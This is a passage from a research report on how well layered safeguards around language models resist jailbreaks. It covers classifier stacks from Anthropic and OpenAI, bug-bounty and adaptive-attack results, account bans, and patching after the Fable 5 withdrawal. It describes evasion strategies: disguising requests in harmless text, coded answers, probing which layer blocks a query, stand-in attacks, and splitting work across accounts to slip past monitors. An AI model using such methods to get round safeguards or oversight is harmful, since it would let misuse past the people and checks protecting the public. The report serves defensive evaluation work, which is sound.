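He and colleagues attacked three combinations of defences. The first compares the classifier's predictions for an image and for simplified copies of it. The second uses a group of specialist classifiers that have to agree. The inventors of these two had chosen the parts to complement each other. For the third, He and colleagues combined three unrelated detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it.

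The attacker beat all three combinations with changes that He and colleagues considered small. Combining the three detectors raised the size of the change needed from 0.11 to 0.18, and the specialists raised it by 81% compared with a single classifier. Even with these increases, the altered images would still have looked normal to people. In one test on small colour images, beating the defence that compares simplified copies took a smaller change (0.60) than beating one of its components alone (0.95).

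He et al. explain the weak results by showing how often an attack on one detector also fooled another. The table gives the success rates for the three detectors, which are named after their inventors.

| Attack designed to fool | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

A second layer adds protection only by stopping attacks that have already beaten the first. Feinman's detector stops only 8% of attacks that beat Metzen's, while Metzen's stops 82% of attacks designed to fool Feinman's. An attacker who knows about both will start by beating Metzen's, so the 8% is the better guide to how well the pair works.

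These results count against building a strong defence out of weak parts, but they don't carry over directly to a chatbot. The attacker could see inside every detector and adjust one image against all of them together, which a black-box attacker can't do. The size of a change to an image also can't be converted into a number of queries. Three extra layers that barely slow down a fully informed attacker might do much more to slow down one who has only a chat window.

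Later work on images was more hopeful. *ATHENA* (2020) found that two or three defences were rarely enough to cover every kind of attack, but that many weak defences could complement each other if they were diverse enough. This suggests choosing layers for their differences. It is compatible with the results of He and colleagues, who tested small combinations against an attacker who knew everything.

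### What makes layers differ

In the most deliberate version of this, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity", the designer makes each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Keeping the development teams apart only removes some of the reasons layers fail together.

Choosing the layers with the best individual scores can be a mistake. Suppose an attacker uses role-play half the time and coded text the other half. A developer who already has filter A wants to add either B or C. Assume the filters fail independently within each type of attack.

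| Filter or pair | Misses role-play | Misses coded text | Misses on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| A and B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A and C | 22.5% | 0.5% | 11.5% |

Although C is the better filter on its own, B is the better one to add to A. B's advantage grows once the attacker adapts. Someone who uses only role-play needs between four and five tries on average against A and C, but 20 against A and B. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack instead of publishing one average.

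In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Expanding a set of fixed rules cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the expansion caught nothing new that had got past any combination of three AI judges.

Designers can make layers different by having them check different text. An innocent-looking question can pass the input filter and still produce an answer that the output filter blocks. McKenzie and colleagues did not show their output filter the user's request, because a disguise that fooled the input filter might have fooled the output filter too.

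A layer also can't stop an attack in text that it never receives. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with invented but plausible numbers. If the model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input filter stops 70%, an output filter stops 50%, and the three fail independently, 6% of attacks get through. But if the attacker hides the instructions in a document that the system looks up later, the input filter never checks them. In this example, adding the input filter lowers the success rate only from 80% to 76%.

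Training data matters for a similar reason. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that two filters trained mainly on English may both fail on Telugu written in Latin letters. They also expect a judge model to make the same mistakes as the model it checks if both come from the same family. Using models from different suppliers may help, but evidence that capable models make similar errors suggests this won't be enough.

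Layers can differ more deeply by using different kinds of signal. Yang compared pairs of safeguards on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Any two AI judges together were worth only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while a judge and a set of fixed rules were worth about 1.9 to 2.1. No attacker was adapting to the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a second safeguard of a different kind can add more than a second AI judge.

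Baracaldo also distinguishes "hard" enforcement, where a fixed rule always gives the same result, from "soft" enforcement, where a model decides. Rewording a request cannot get it past a permission check. But hard rules work only where somebody can state exactly what to forbid. A rule can block a list of words, but recognising hateful speech in general takes a model. For dangerous questions about chemistry, most of the layers will probably have to be soft.

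A safeguard can also differ from the others by monitoring the main model's internal signals. Timm and colleagues argue that a probe on these signals can be harder to get around than a text filter, because it depends on how the model processes the request. But Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that many safeguards depend on the same underlying model, so an input that pushes that model into unusual behaviour could mislead several of them together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations, which would at least reduce what they have in common.

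Finally, a provider can avoid telling users which layer blocked them. McKenzie and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows this can beat the layers one at a time. In the worked example, withholding it raises the number of tries needed from 15 towards 125, provided that every block looks the same from outside. It doesn't help against a shared weakness, because an attempt that beats all three layers at once never triggers a block. The attacker in that example still needs only about 10 tries.

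## How have layered safeguards held up when tested?

In published tests, filters around a model have made jailbreaks much harder to find, but testers who could adapt to the filters have often eventually succeeded. The most detailed results come from Anthropic, which has paid people to attack several versions of one system.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected a Claude model with an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the classifier has to act early.

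The "constitution" lists, in plain English, what the system should allow and forbid. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers translated and reworded these, added known styles of jailbreak, and trained the classifiers on the results. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data.

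The team designed the two classifiers to complement each other. An answer written in code might get past the output classifier, so they trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code. This approach is close to what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method, depending on how many of the questions it worked on. Anthropic told them how the system worked and, after a first submission, which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

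An answer passed if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report passed on more than five. Some of the best reports also exploited the grading, for instance with answers that gained marks by being very long.

This is a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. An improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test with chemical-weapons questions, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. That test used a fixed set of attacks, though, and human attackers did better. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation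 system produced one universal jailbreak.

One report from the prototype test also looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar problems in its own products, where configuration faults let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Such faults can defeat several good filters at once, and testing the classifiers alone wouldn't reveal them.

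### Adding one safeguard at a time

Sharma and colleagues also ran a 10% sample of the prompts from the prototype test against versions of the system with more and more safeguards. The last column below is recalculated from their rounded figures.

| Safeguards in place | Prompts that succeeded | Share of the remaining successes that the new safeguard stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Refusal training | 14% | 12% |
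| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 86% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 75% |

This comes closest to a public measurement of what each layer adds. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the prompts that had got past every earlier layer, so the two classifiers didn't share all their weaknesses.

Sharma and colleagues don't report what share of attacks the output classifier stops when used alone, so we can't tell how correlated the two classifiers' failures were. A share of 75% would mean that they fail independently, while 95% would mean that the attacks that beat the input classifier were also unusually hard for the output classifier.

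The table also overstates how well refusal training works. People wrote these prompts to beat the whole prototype, often by making the question look so harmless that even the unprotected model revealed little. Someone facing refusal training alone would use more direct attacks. In the automated test, which used a different set of jailbreaks, a Claude model with only refusal training failed 86% of the time, compared with 14% in the table.

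### The rebuilt version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that further testing found two general weaknesses in the paired classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model phrase its answer so that it looked innocent unless read alongside the question.

These disguises made the model's answers less accurate. On a hard multiple-choice science test, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49% and 32%, where guessing would score about 25%. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and attackers can look for those.

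Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. McKenzie and colleagues had hidden the question from their output filter. A filter that reads the question can recognise a coded answer, but the question also gives the attacker another way to influence the filter. Anthropic's results favour reading the question.

The company later added a first stage that uses little compute to screen all traffic, then replaced that stage with a probe on the main model's internal signals. The table compares the four versions. A high-risk jailbreak here is one that gets the model to answer at least six of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

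| System | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries per high-risk jailbreak | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
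| Probe, then external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the original pair answered all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found one jailbreak of the exchange classifier that did the same, after 100 hours. Nobody found one for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the version with two external classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version may not have been tested in the same way.

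The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final version were no better than the original pair, testers would expect to find 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions combined provide better evidence, with eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. This comparison is still imperfect because the versions guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time.

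One attacker would not need 198,000 queries, because that total covers all the testers, including those who made no progress. The person who found the one high-risk jailbreak of the final version took 30 hours, which is roughly 3,400 queries at the testers' average pace of about 114 an hour. That is far more than five, but one determined person could send that many.

### Stages are not always layers

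The final version has two stages, but they don't work like two barriers in a row. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe's score is too low, the exchange never reaches the external classifier. An attacker can therefore succeed by getting past either stage. If the screen misses a fraction m₁ of attacks, and the second stage misses a fraction m₂ of those it receives, the whole arrangement misses

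m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂.

An attack gets through this arrangement if either stage misses it, so miss rates of 2% and 5% combine to 6.9%, which is worse than either stage alone. Two independent barriers with the same miss rates would let through only 0.1%. Anthropic keeps the first stage's miss rate low by making the screen over-sensitive, which does little harm because a flagged exchange gets a second look instead of a refusal. The arrangement saves a great deal of computing, but it should count as one layer.

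The gain in robustness comes from combining two different kinds of classifier. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from human jailbreak attempts, the probe and a small external classifier together did clearly better than two external classifiers. The mixed pair's scores were also less correlated, although Anthropic had trained all the classifiers on similar data. This supports the idea that a model's internal signals contain information a text filter misses. But the attacks were fixed, and nobody had designed them to fool the probe.

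### The stacks around current models

OpenAI describes a longer list of safeguards for GPT-5.6, and kept the same basic design for GPT-6 Astra.

| Safeguard | What it checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request, inside the main model | Decline, or give a safer answer |
| Activation classifiers | Internal signals while the model writes | Pause the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it |
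| Topic classifier | Messages in every conversation | Send biological, chemical and cyber content to the reasoning monitor |
| Reasoning monitor | Whatever the topic classifier flags | Block the answer |
| Account review | Patterns of behaviour over time | Tighten restrictions on the account or close it |

The topic classifier is another initial screen and the reasoning monitor a second check, so together they too amount to one layer. OpenAI uses the activation classifiers only in higher-risk cases, and left them out of Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing something the user didn't ask for. This monitor targets the model's own misbehaviour, not jailbreaks. It runs while the model works, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

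Both system cards say that OpenAI trains the models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is the right aim, and few developers state it so directly, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that developing safeguards separately isn't enough to achieve it. The cards make the statement only about biology, and they don't report a correlation that would show whether the approach worked.

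The figures for GPT-5.6 allow a rough calculation of the correlation between two checks, one on the prompt and one on the answer. OpenAI reports how many harmful test cases each check caught and how many its monitoring system caught overall. The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. If so, Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula gives the correlations in the last row.

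| GPT-5.6 monitoring system | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Missed when checking the prompt | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Missed when checking the answer | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Missed overall | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Expected overall if the checks failed independently | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Implied correlation between failures | 0.39 | 0.82 |

In cyber, checking the answer alone catches 79.8% of cases, and adding the prompt check raises this only to 80.6%. The same system does both checks, so a high correlation between their misses would be expected, and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases. Still, multiplying the two miss rates, as if the checks failed independently, would underestimate the failures almost fourfold.

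Anthropic has published less about the structure of its newest safeguards, but it says that Fable 5's classifiers look for jailbreak attempts as well as other misuse. On cyber tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, the older model that handles blocked requests. This is good evidence that the classifiers catch ordinary cyber requests, but it doesn't show how well they catch disguised ones.

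Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyber tasks. Fable 5.1's classifiers still produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Less is known about Google's safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind had pledged to deploy similar defences soon. FAR.AI's test in July 2026 suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro's external safeguards were much stronger for biology than for other domains.

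### An open stack and an attack built for it

Outsiders can't examine the separate layers of a commercial safeguard system, so McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, built their own from public components. They protected Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, with input and output filters that ran on smaller models. They set the filters so that the system refused 15% of harmless queries. Few products would be usable with that many refusals, so the test favoured the defender.

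The researchers tested six kinds of filter against three standard attacks. Many of the filters did badly, and most were especially weak on the more dangerous of two sets of requests. The best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers had shown some examples and asked to judge the text. It beat ShieldGemma, a specialised filter based on the same model. With Gemma 2 as the filter, the standard attacks had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no innocent use.

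The researchers then designed an attack for the whole stack, and it succeeded on 71% of the same requests against the same defences. It used one of the failed standard attacks as a component, so the improvement came from fitting the attack to the filters. The 71% was the best result from four versions, but a real attacker would also keep the best one.

A version of the attack that McKenzie and colleagues prepared on a stand-in system succeeded 33% of the time. They say the attack needs no access to the target, which isn't quite accurate, because they saved time by choosing the best candidates with tests on the target's individual components. They expect it would fail against an output filter that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems can interrupt an answer partway through, so the 33% figure shouldn't be applied to them. The researchers still report finding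 vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their safeguards separately.

### What the layers did to the query count

The layers made the attack take much longer to prepare. Against the bare model, the standard attack needed at most 40 rewordings of each request. Preparing the attack on the full stack took 507 hours of computing on H100 chips, or about $1,000 at $2 an hour. The published settings imply at least 800,000 trial queries across all the runs, and at least 25,000 for one run against each filter.

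The layers made finding a working attack much harder, but once the search was over, the attacker again needed at most 40 queries per request. The layers also made success less likely, since even the best version of the attack succeeded less often than the standard attack had on the unprotected model.

The version with a 33% success rate needed only 15 hours of computing. Its search ran mostly on the attacker's own machines, where a provider can't detect it the way it could detect 25,000 strange queries. Stand-in attacks are therefore a bigger threat to layered systems than their lower success rate suggests.

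McKenzie and colleagues recommend defences against both kinds of attack. A provider can make every refusal look alike by having the main model write them all. It should also run each query through every stage even after one has flagged it, because a fast refusal would reveal that an early filter flagged the query.

Stand-in attacks are harder to prevent. The researchers advise against releasing the filters or closely related models publicly, or offering them as a moderation service that anyone can query. They also suggest training filters on private data or building them from unreleased models, so that an attacker's stand-in is a poor match.

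### Why attacks on bare models are a poor test

An attack designed for a model without a filter only has to make the model comply, and it may do so with elaborate wording that a filter would detect immediately. If a developer adds a filter and reruns the old attack, the success rate collapses, but this shows only that the filter stops that particular attack. Someone trying to break the new system would write a different attack.

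The drop from a high success rate to 0%, and the rise to 71%, show how large the error can be. Single defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the defences had near-zero rates in their original evaluations. They tested the defences individually and gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so the result is little evidence of how many queries a full stack can withstand. But it does show that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that any safeguard works.

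Adaptive testing also finds flaws that are harmless until someone combines them. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. Its testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and about half their attempts succeeded. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

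Fixed attacks are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. OpenAI used them this way on Astra. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but its searches for new jailbreaks still found some.

### The missing measurements

No public test has removed the layers of a current production system one at a time and let attackers adapt to each version. Anthropic's comparison comes closest, but it used saved prompts and a prototype that could not be sold as a product. In 2025 OpenAI switched off some safeguards to let the UK AI Security Institute probe parts of its system, but OpenAI's account doesn't include results for each layer.

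Separate tests of refusals and monitoring don't show how many harmful requests would get past both. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the severe biology prompts in OpenAI's refusal test, and the monitoring system missed 5.2% of the biology cases in its own test. Multiplying these rates to get a combined failure rate of 0.3% would be unreliable, because the two tests used different cases and refusals and monitoring may well fail on the same requests.

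Finding out would take two kinds of experiment. To measure what a layer adds, testers should attack the system with and without it, adapting their attacks to each version and using the same query budget for both. To measure correlation between safeguards, they should test every safeguard on the same prompts, as Alotaibi and Ahmed advise, including prompts that an earlier safeguard would normally block before they reached a later one.

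Anthropic is well placed to run the first experiment. Fable and Mythos are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers added, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card. Attacking both would show the classifiers' combined effect, but not the effect of each classifier.

Developers have a reason to keep some of this private, since attackers could use a list of each layer's miss rates to decide where to start. OpenAI already leaves details out of its public safeguards summary for that reason. But a developer could publish the correlation between two safeguards without revealing either one's miss rate or the prompts that beat them. For OpenAI's biology safeguards, that correlation would measure how independent separate training had made their failures.

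## What can monitoring, bans and patches do against an attack of few queries?

A filter checks one exchange at a time, so an attacker who has failed a thousand times can try again. Over longer periods, the provider can also count the failures and close the account, and it can patch a weakness once somebody reports it. These layers work well against a slow search, but an attacker who needs only five queries leaves the provider very few failures to count.

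### From a flag to a ban

According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, if monitors flag an exchange and the account passes a risk threshold, an automated system reviews the account in more depth, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply to a programme for vetted researchers, or withdraw the most sensitive capabilities. In the most worrying cases it suspends or bans the account.

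OpenAI kept these steps for Astra. In cybersecurity, Astra applies a stricter boundary to risky accounts, which rules out most of the dual-use work (work that could help either attackers or defenders) allowed under the standard boundary. The monitors also read more context for these users. A wrongly suspected user therefore loses some functions instead of the whole account.

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, which may send all its traffic from one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional, and if an app leaves it out, OpenAI can't easily tell whether ten flagged requests came from one attacker or ten ordinary users.

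### A simple model of bans

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the provider flags a failed attempt with probability d, and b flags bring a ban. A failure that nobody notices changes nothing, so what matters is whether a success or a flag comes next. It is a flag with probability

f = (1 − p)d / [p + (1 − p)d].

The attacker loses the account if b flags come before the first success, which happens with probability f^b. The chance of succeeding before the ban is therefore

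1 − [(1 − p)d / (p + (1 − p)d)]^b.

The table applies this to the earlier examples, in which each layer stops four attempts in five, and to a much stronger system for comparison.

| Safeguards before the ban | p | Three flags, half of failures flagged | Three flags, 90% of failures flagged | One flag, half of failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.2 | 70% | 52% | 33% |
| Three layers, with one attempt in ten beating all | 0.101 | 46% | 30% | 18% |
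| Three layers that fail independently | 0.008 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| A much stronger system | 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

When p is small, the formula is close to bp/d, so halving p roughly halves the attacker's chance of success. When p is large, halving it reduces that chance by a smaller proportion. If accounts are banned at the third flag and half of failures are flagged, cutting p from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the chance only from 92% to 70%. Even if the provider noticed every failure and banned the account immediately, an attacker with a p of 0.2 would have a 20% chance on each new account.

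Bans therefore work best when other layers slow the attacker's search. This is a reason to layer defences even if the layers don't fail independently. However, the layers must lower p a great deal, and a weakness that the filters share can prevent that.

RedAgent's results give a rough idea of how bans would have affected a fast attack. It averaged 3.76 queries on GPT-4, which corresponds to a success probability of about 0.27 per query. If the provider flags half the failures, the attack has an 80% chance of succeeding before a third flag. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where RedAgent needed about 24 queries per success once failures are counted, the chance is about 22%. These figures don't account for the differences in difficulty between goals.

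Making the model stricter with risky accounts also helps. If p is 0.2 until the first flag and 0.05 afterwards, the chance of success before the third flag falls from 70% to 45%, even though the provider bans accounts no sooner.

### An attack that drew many flags

The UK AI Security Institute tested an automated attack that could search for jailbreaks without being banned. The attack is described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), and its only feedback is whether the system blocked each query. It found universal jailbreaks for two safeguard systems from late 2025, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

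| | Constitutional Classifiers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Input classifier (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score on new biology questions | 25.5%, or 68% with simple follow-up prompting | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 tries per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with follow-up prompting | 94.3% |

The scores show how many of the expected technical details an answer contained. As with RedAgent, the averages leave out attempts that got no answer, so they overstate what a typical attempt would yield. The attack also targeted only the classifiers, so the researchers used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals.

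The search cost very little money but was easy to notice. Davies and colleagues say only that the number of flags was large. If the system had flagged just one query in a hundred, developing the attack on Anthropic's classifiers would have drawn 6,600 flags. With a ban after every three flags, the attacker would have lost 2,200 accounts. If it had flagged half the queries, the attacker would have lost 110,000.

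The companies had exempted the test accounts from bans. Davies and colleagues say an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned. The result is therefore evidence that classifiers alone can fail, but it doesn't show that the same search would succeed against the complete system.

In a summary of its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* for general readers, the UK AI Security Institute recommends batch monitoring, which means looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one alone. The simplest version counts flags on one account. A more ambitious version would also link accounts that send similar requests. The institute thinks improving the classifiers may not be enough, because the attack is a general method that a developer can't remove by fixing one flaw.

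Better classifiers may still slow the attack down. Anthropic repeated it and found early signs that probes resist it better than text filters. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may also help, even if the attack can beat each one alone. Both companies have since added defences.

The attack also took a lot of skill. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. People can find jailbreaks with far fewer queries. The person who found the one high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's rebuilt classifiers probably sent about 3,400. A monitor that detects only hundreds of thousands of automated queries would miss someone like that. An ordinary ban rule might catch them, since it would have closed more than 560 accounts if half of those queries had been flagged.

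### How attackers can avoid the count

Bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. In the example with a p of 0.001, the attacker succeeds on about 0.6% of accounts and so needs 167 on average. An attacker could open that many in about three hours if each takes an email address and a minute, but few people could if each requires a verified identity. With a p of 0.2, the attacker needs only 1.4 accounts on average, so identity checks make little difference to the search.

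An attacker can also split the work into steps that look acceptable by themselves and spread them across several sessions, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI includes such users in Astra's threat model. A monitor that reviews each account separately may never receive enough of the project to detect it.

An attacker can also search on a substitute model, where the provider can't see the failures. If each attempt at the real target then worked a third of the time, in line with McKenzie and colleagues' result, the attacker would have an 87% chance of success before the third flag. Success depends on the target, though, and Davies and colleagues knew of no attack prepared on a substitute that had found a universal jailbreak for either of the systems they tested.

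Buying or copying a jailbreak almost completely defeats a ban based on counting flags, because someone else has already done the searching. A universal jailbreak that works three times in four has a 99.7% chance of producing at least one answer before the third flag. Bans can stop people from finding such a jailbreak, but once it spreads, the provider needs a patch.

### When one answer isn't enough

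A quick jailbreak matters less if serious harm takes many answers. In its biology threat model, OpenAI says it is "less concerned about a single model response" slipping past one layer. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, which frequent refusals and bans would interrupt. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and the system cards include no measurement of how many answers such a project would take.

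If the hypothesis is right, a provider could miss most exchanges and still be likely to detect the project. Suppose a project takes 50 successful exchanges, and the provider has a 5% chance of detecting each one. The chance that it detects none is 0.95^50, or about 8%. On average, the first detection would come at around the twentieth exchange, before the project was half finished.

This assumes that the chances of detection are independent. Suppose instead that half the attackers use a disguise that the monitor never detects, while the other half face a 10% chance of detection per exchange. The average is still 5%, but half the projects escape notice. Detection also has to lead to action against the whole project. If the attacker divides the work among ten accounts and the provider doesn't link them, the attacker loses only one account with each detection.

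Over a long project, the number of bans an attacker faces depends heavily on the kind of jailbreak. Suppose the provider flags half of all failed attempts and no successful ones, and bans an account after three flags. An attacker whose attempts succeed one time in five will get about 100 flags while collecting 50 answers, enough for 33 bans. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that works three times in four will get about eight flags, enough for two bans. A test that stops at the first answer therefore makes the five-query attack look like a much bigger threat to a long project than it is.

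OpenAI argued similarly in July 2026 that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns. The rise is exponential only if one block ruins the whole run. With a 90% chance of getting through each turn, an attacker completes 50 turns without a block about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can retry blocked turns needs only about 56 attempts to complete all 50, so the effort rises in proportion to the number of turns.

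By September, OpenAI had qualified its position on cyberattacks. Its threat model for Astra still prioritises reusable jailbreaks, but it also covers failures on a single task that enable an important step towards severe harm. This seems right, since an expert who lacks only one working exploit may need just one answer.

AI agents also weaken the argument, because an agent can work through dozens of turns in a single session and may finish the task before anyone reviews the account. Those turns still give a monitor dozens of chances to catch the attack if it reads every turn and can stop the session, but not if it waits for flags to build up over several days. Having many turns also doesn't help much when one jailbreak covers them all, as some of the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 did.

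### How quickly a patch can work

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing very few examples. The researchers used six known types of jailbreak on three models of the time, including GPT-4o, each behind an input filter. In their most successful method, a language model wrote many variations on one example of each type, and the researchers then retrained the filter on these variations and on harmless queries.

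After a single example of each type of attack, the success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold on modified versions that the filter hadn't seen. The filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. Generating more variations helped much more than using a more capable model to write them.

But the researchers chose the modified versions in advance, so no attacker adapted to the retrained filter. They also assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. That assumption is hard to meet when someone uses an attack once and keeps it private, but more reasonable when a jailbreak spreads on a forum, where the developer can find it too.

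Patches and bans can reinforce each other. If a patch reduced the success rate of a universal jailbreak from 75% to 5%, an attacker's chance of getting an answer before the third flag would fall from 99.7% to 26%. How long the benefit lasts depends on how many queries the attacker needs to find a replacement. Finding one in five queries takes only a few minutes, but an attacker who needs another 660,000 has to risk being flagged throughout the search again.

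A patch can also leave related weaknesses in place, as the UK AI Security Institute expected of OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to a patch and the temporary withdrawal of a leading model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern.

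Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* confirms the suspension and reports that the company disagreed with the government and described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak.

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Poireault (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine news report *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, confirms the return and Anthropic's figure.

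The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. Peng and colleagues' filter was much less effective against modified attacks than against familiar ones, and the same may be true here. FAR.AI's later test of Fable 5 is reassuring, but it wasn't designed to find variants of this jailbreak.

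The case is weak evidence of how fast a developer can patch, because the 19 days users waited included the government's review, and the patch may have been ready sooner. It does show how disruptive a withdrawal is, since all of Fable 5's users lost access over a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor.

Anthropic now plans to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids, it proposes to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has opened a programme for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

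### From search time to a risk estimate

A provider still has to decide whether all this delay is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could judge this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns an imaginary developer and a novice with less than $30,000.

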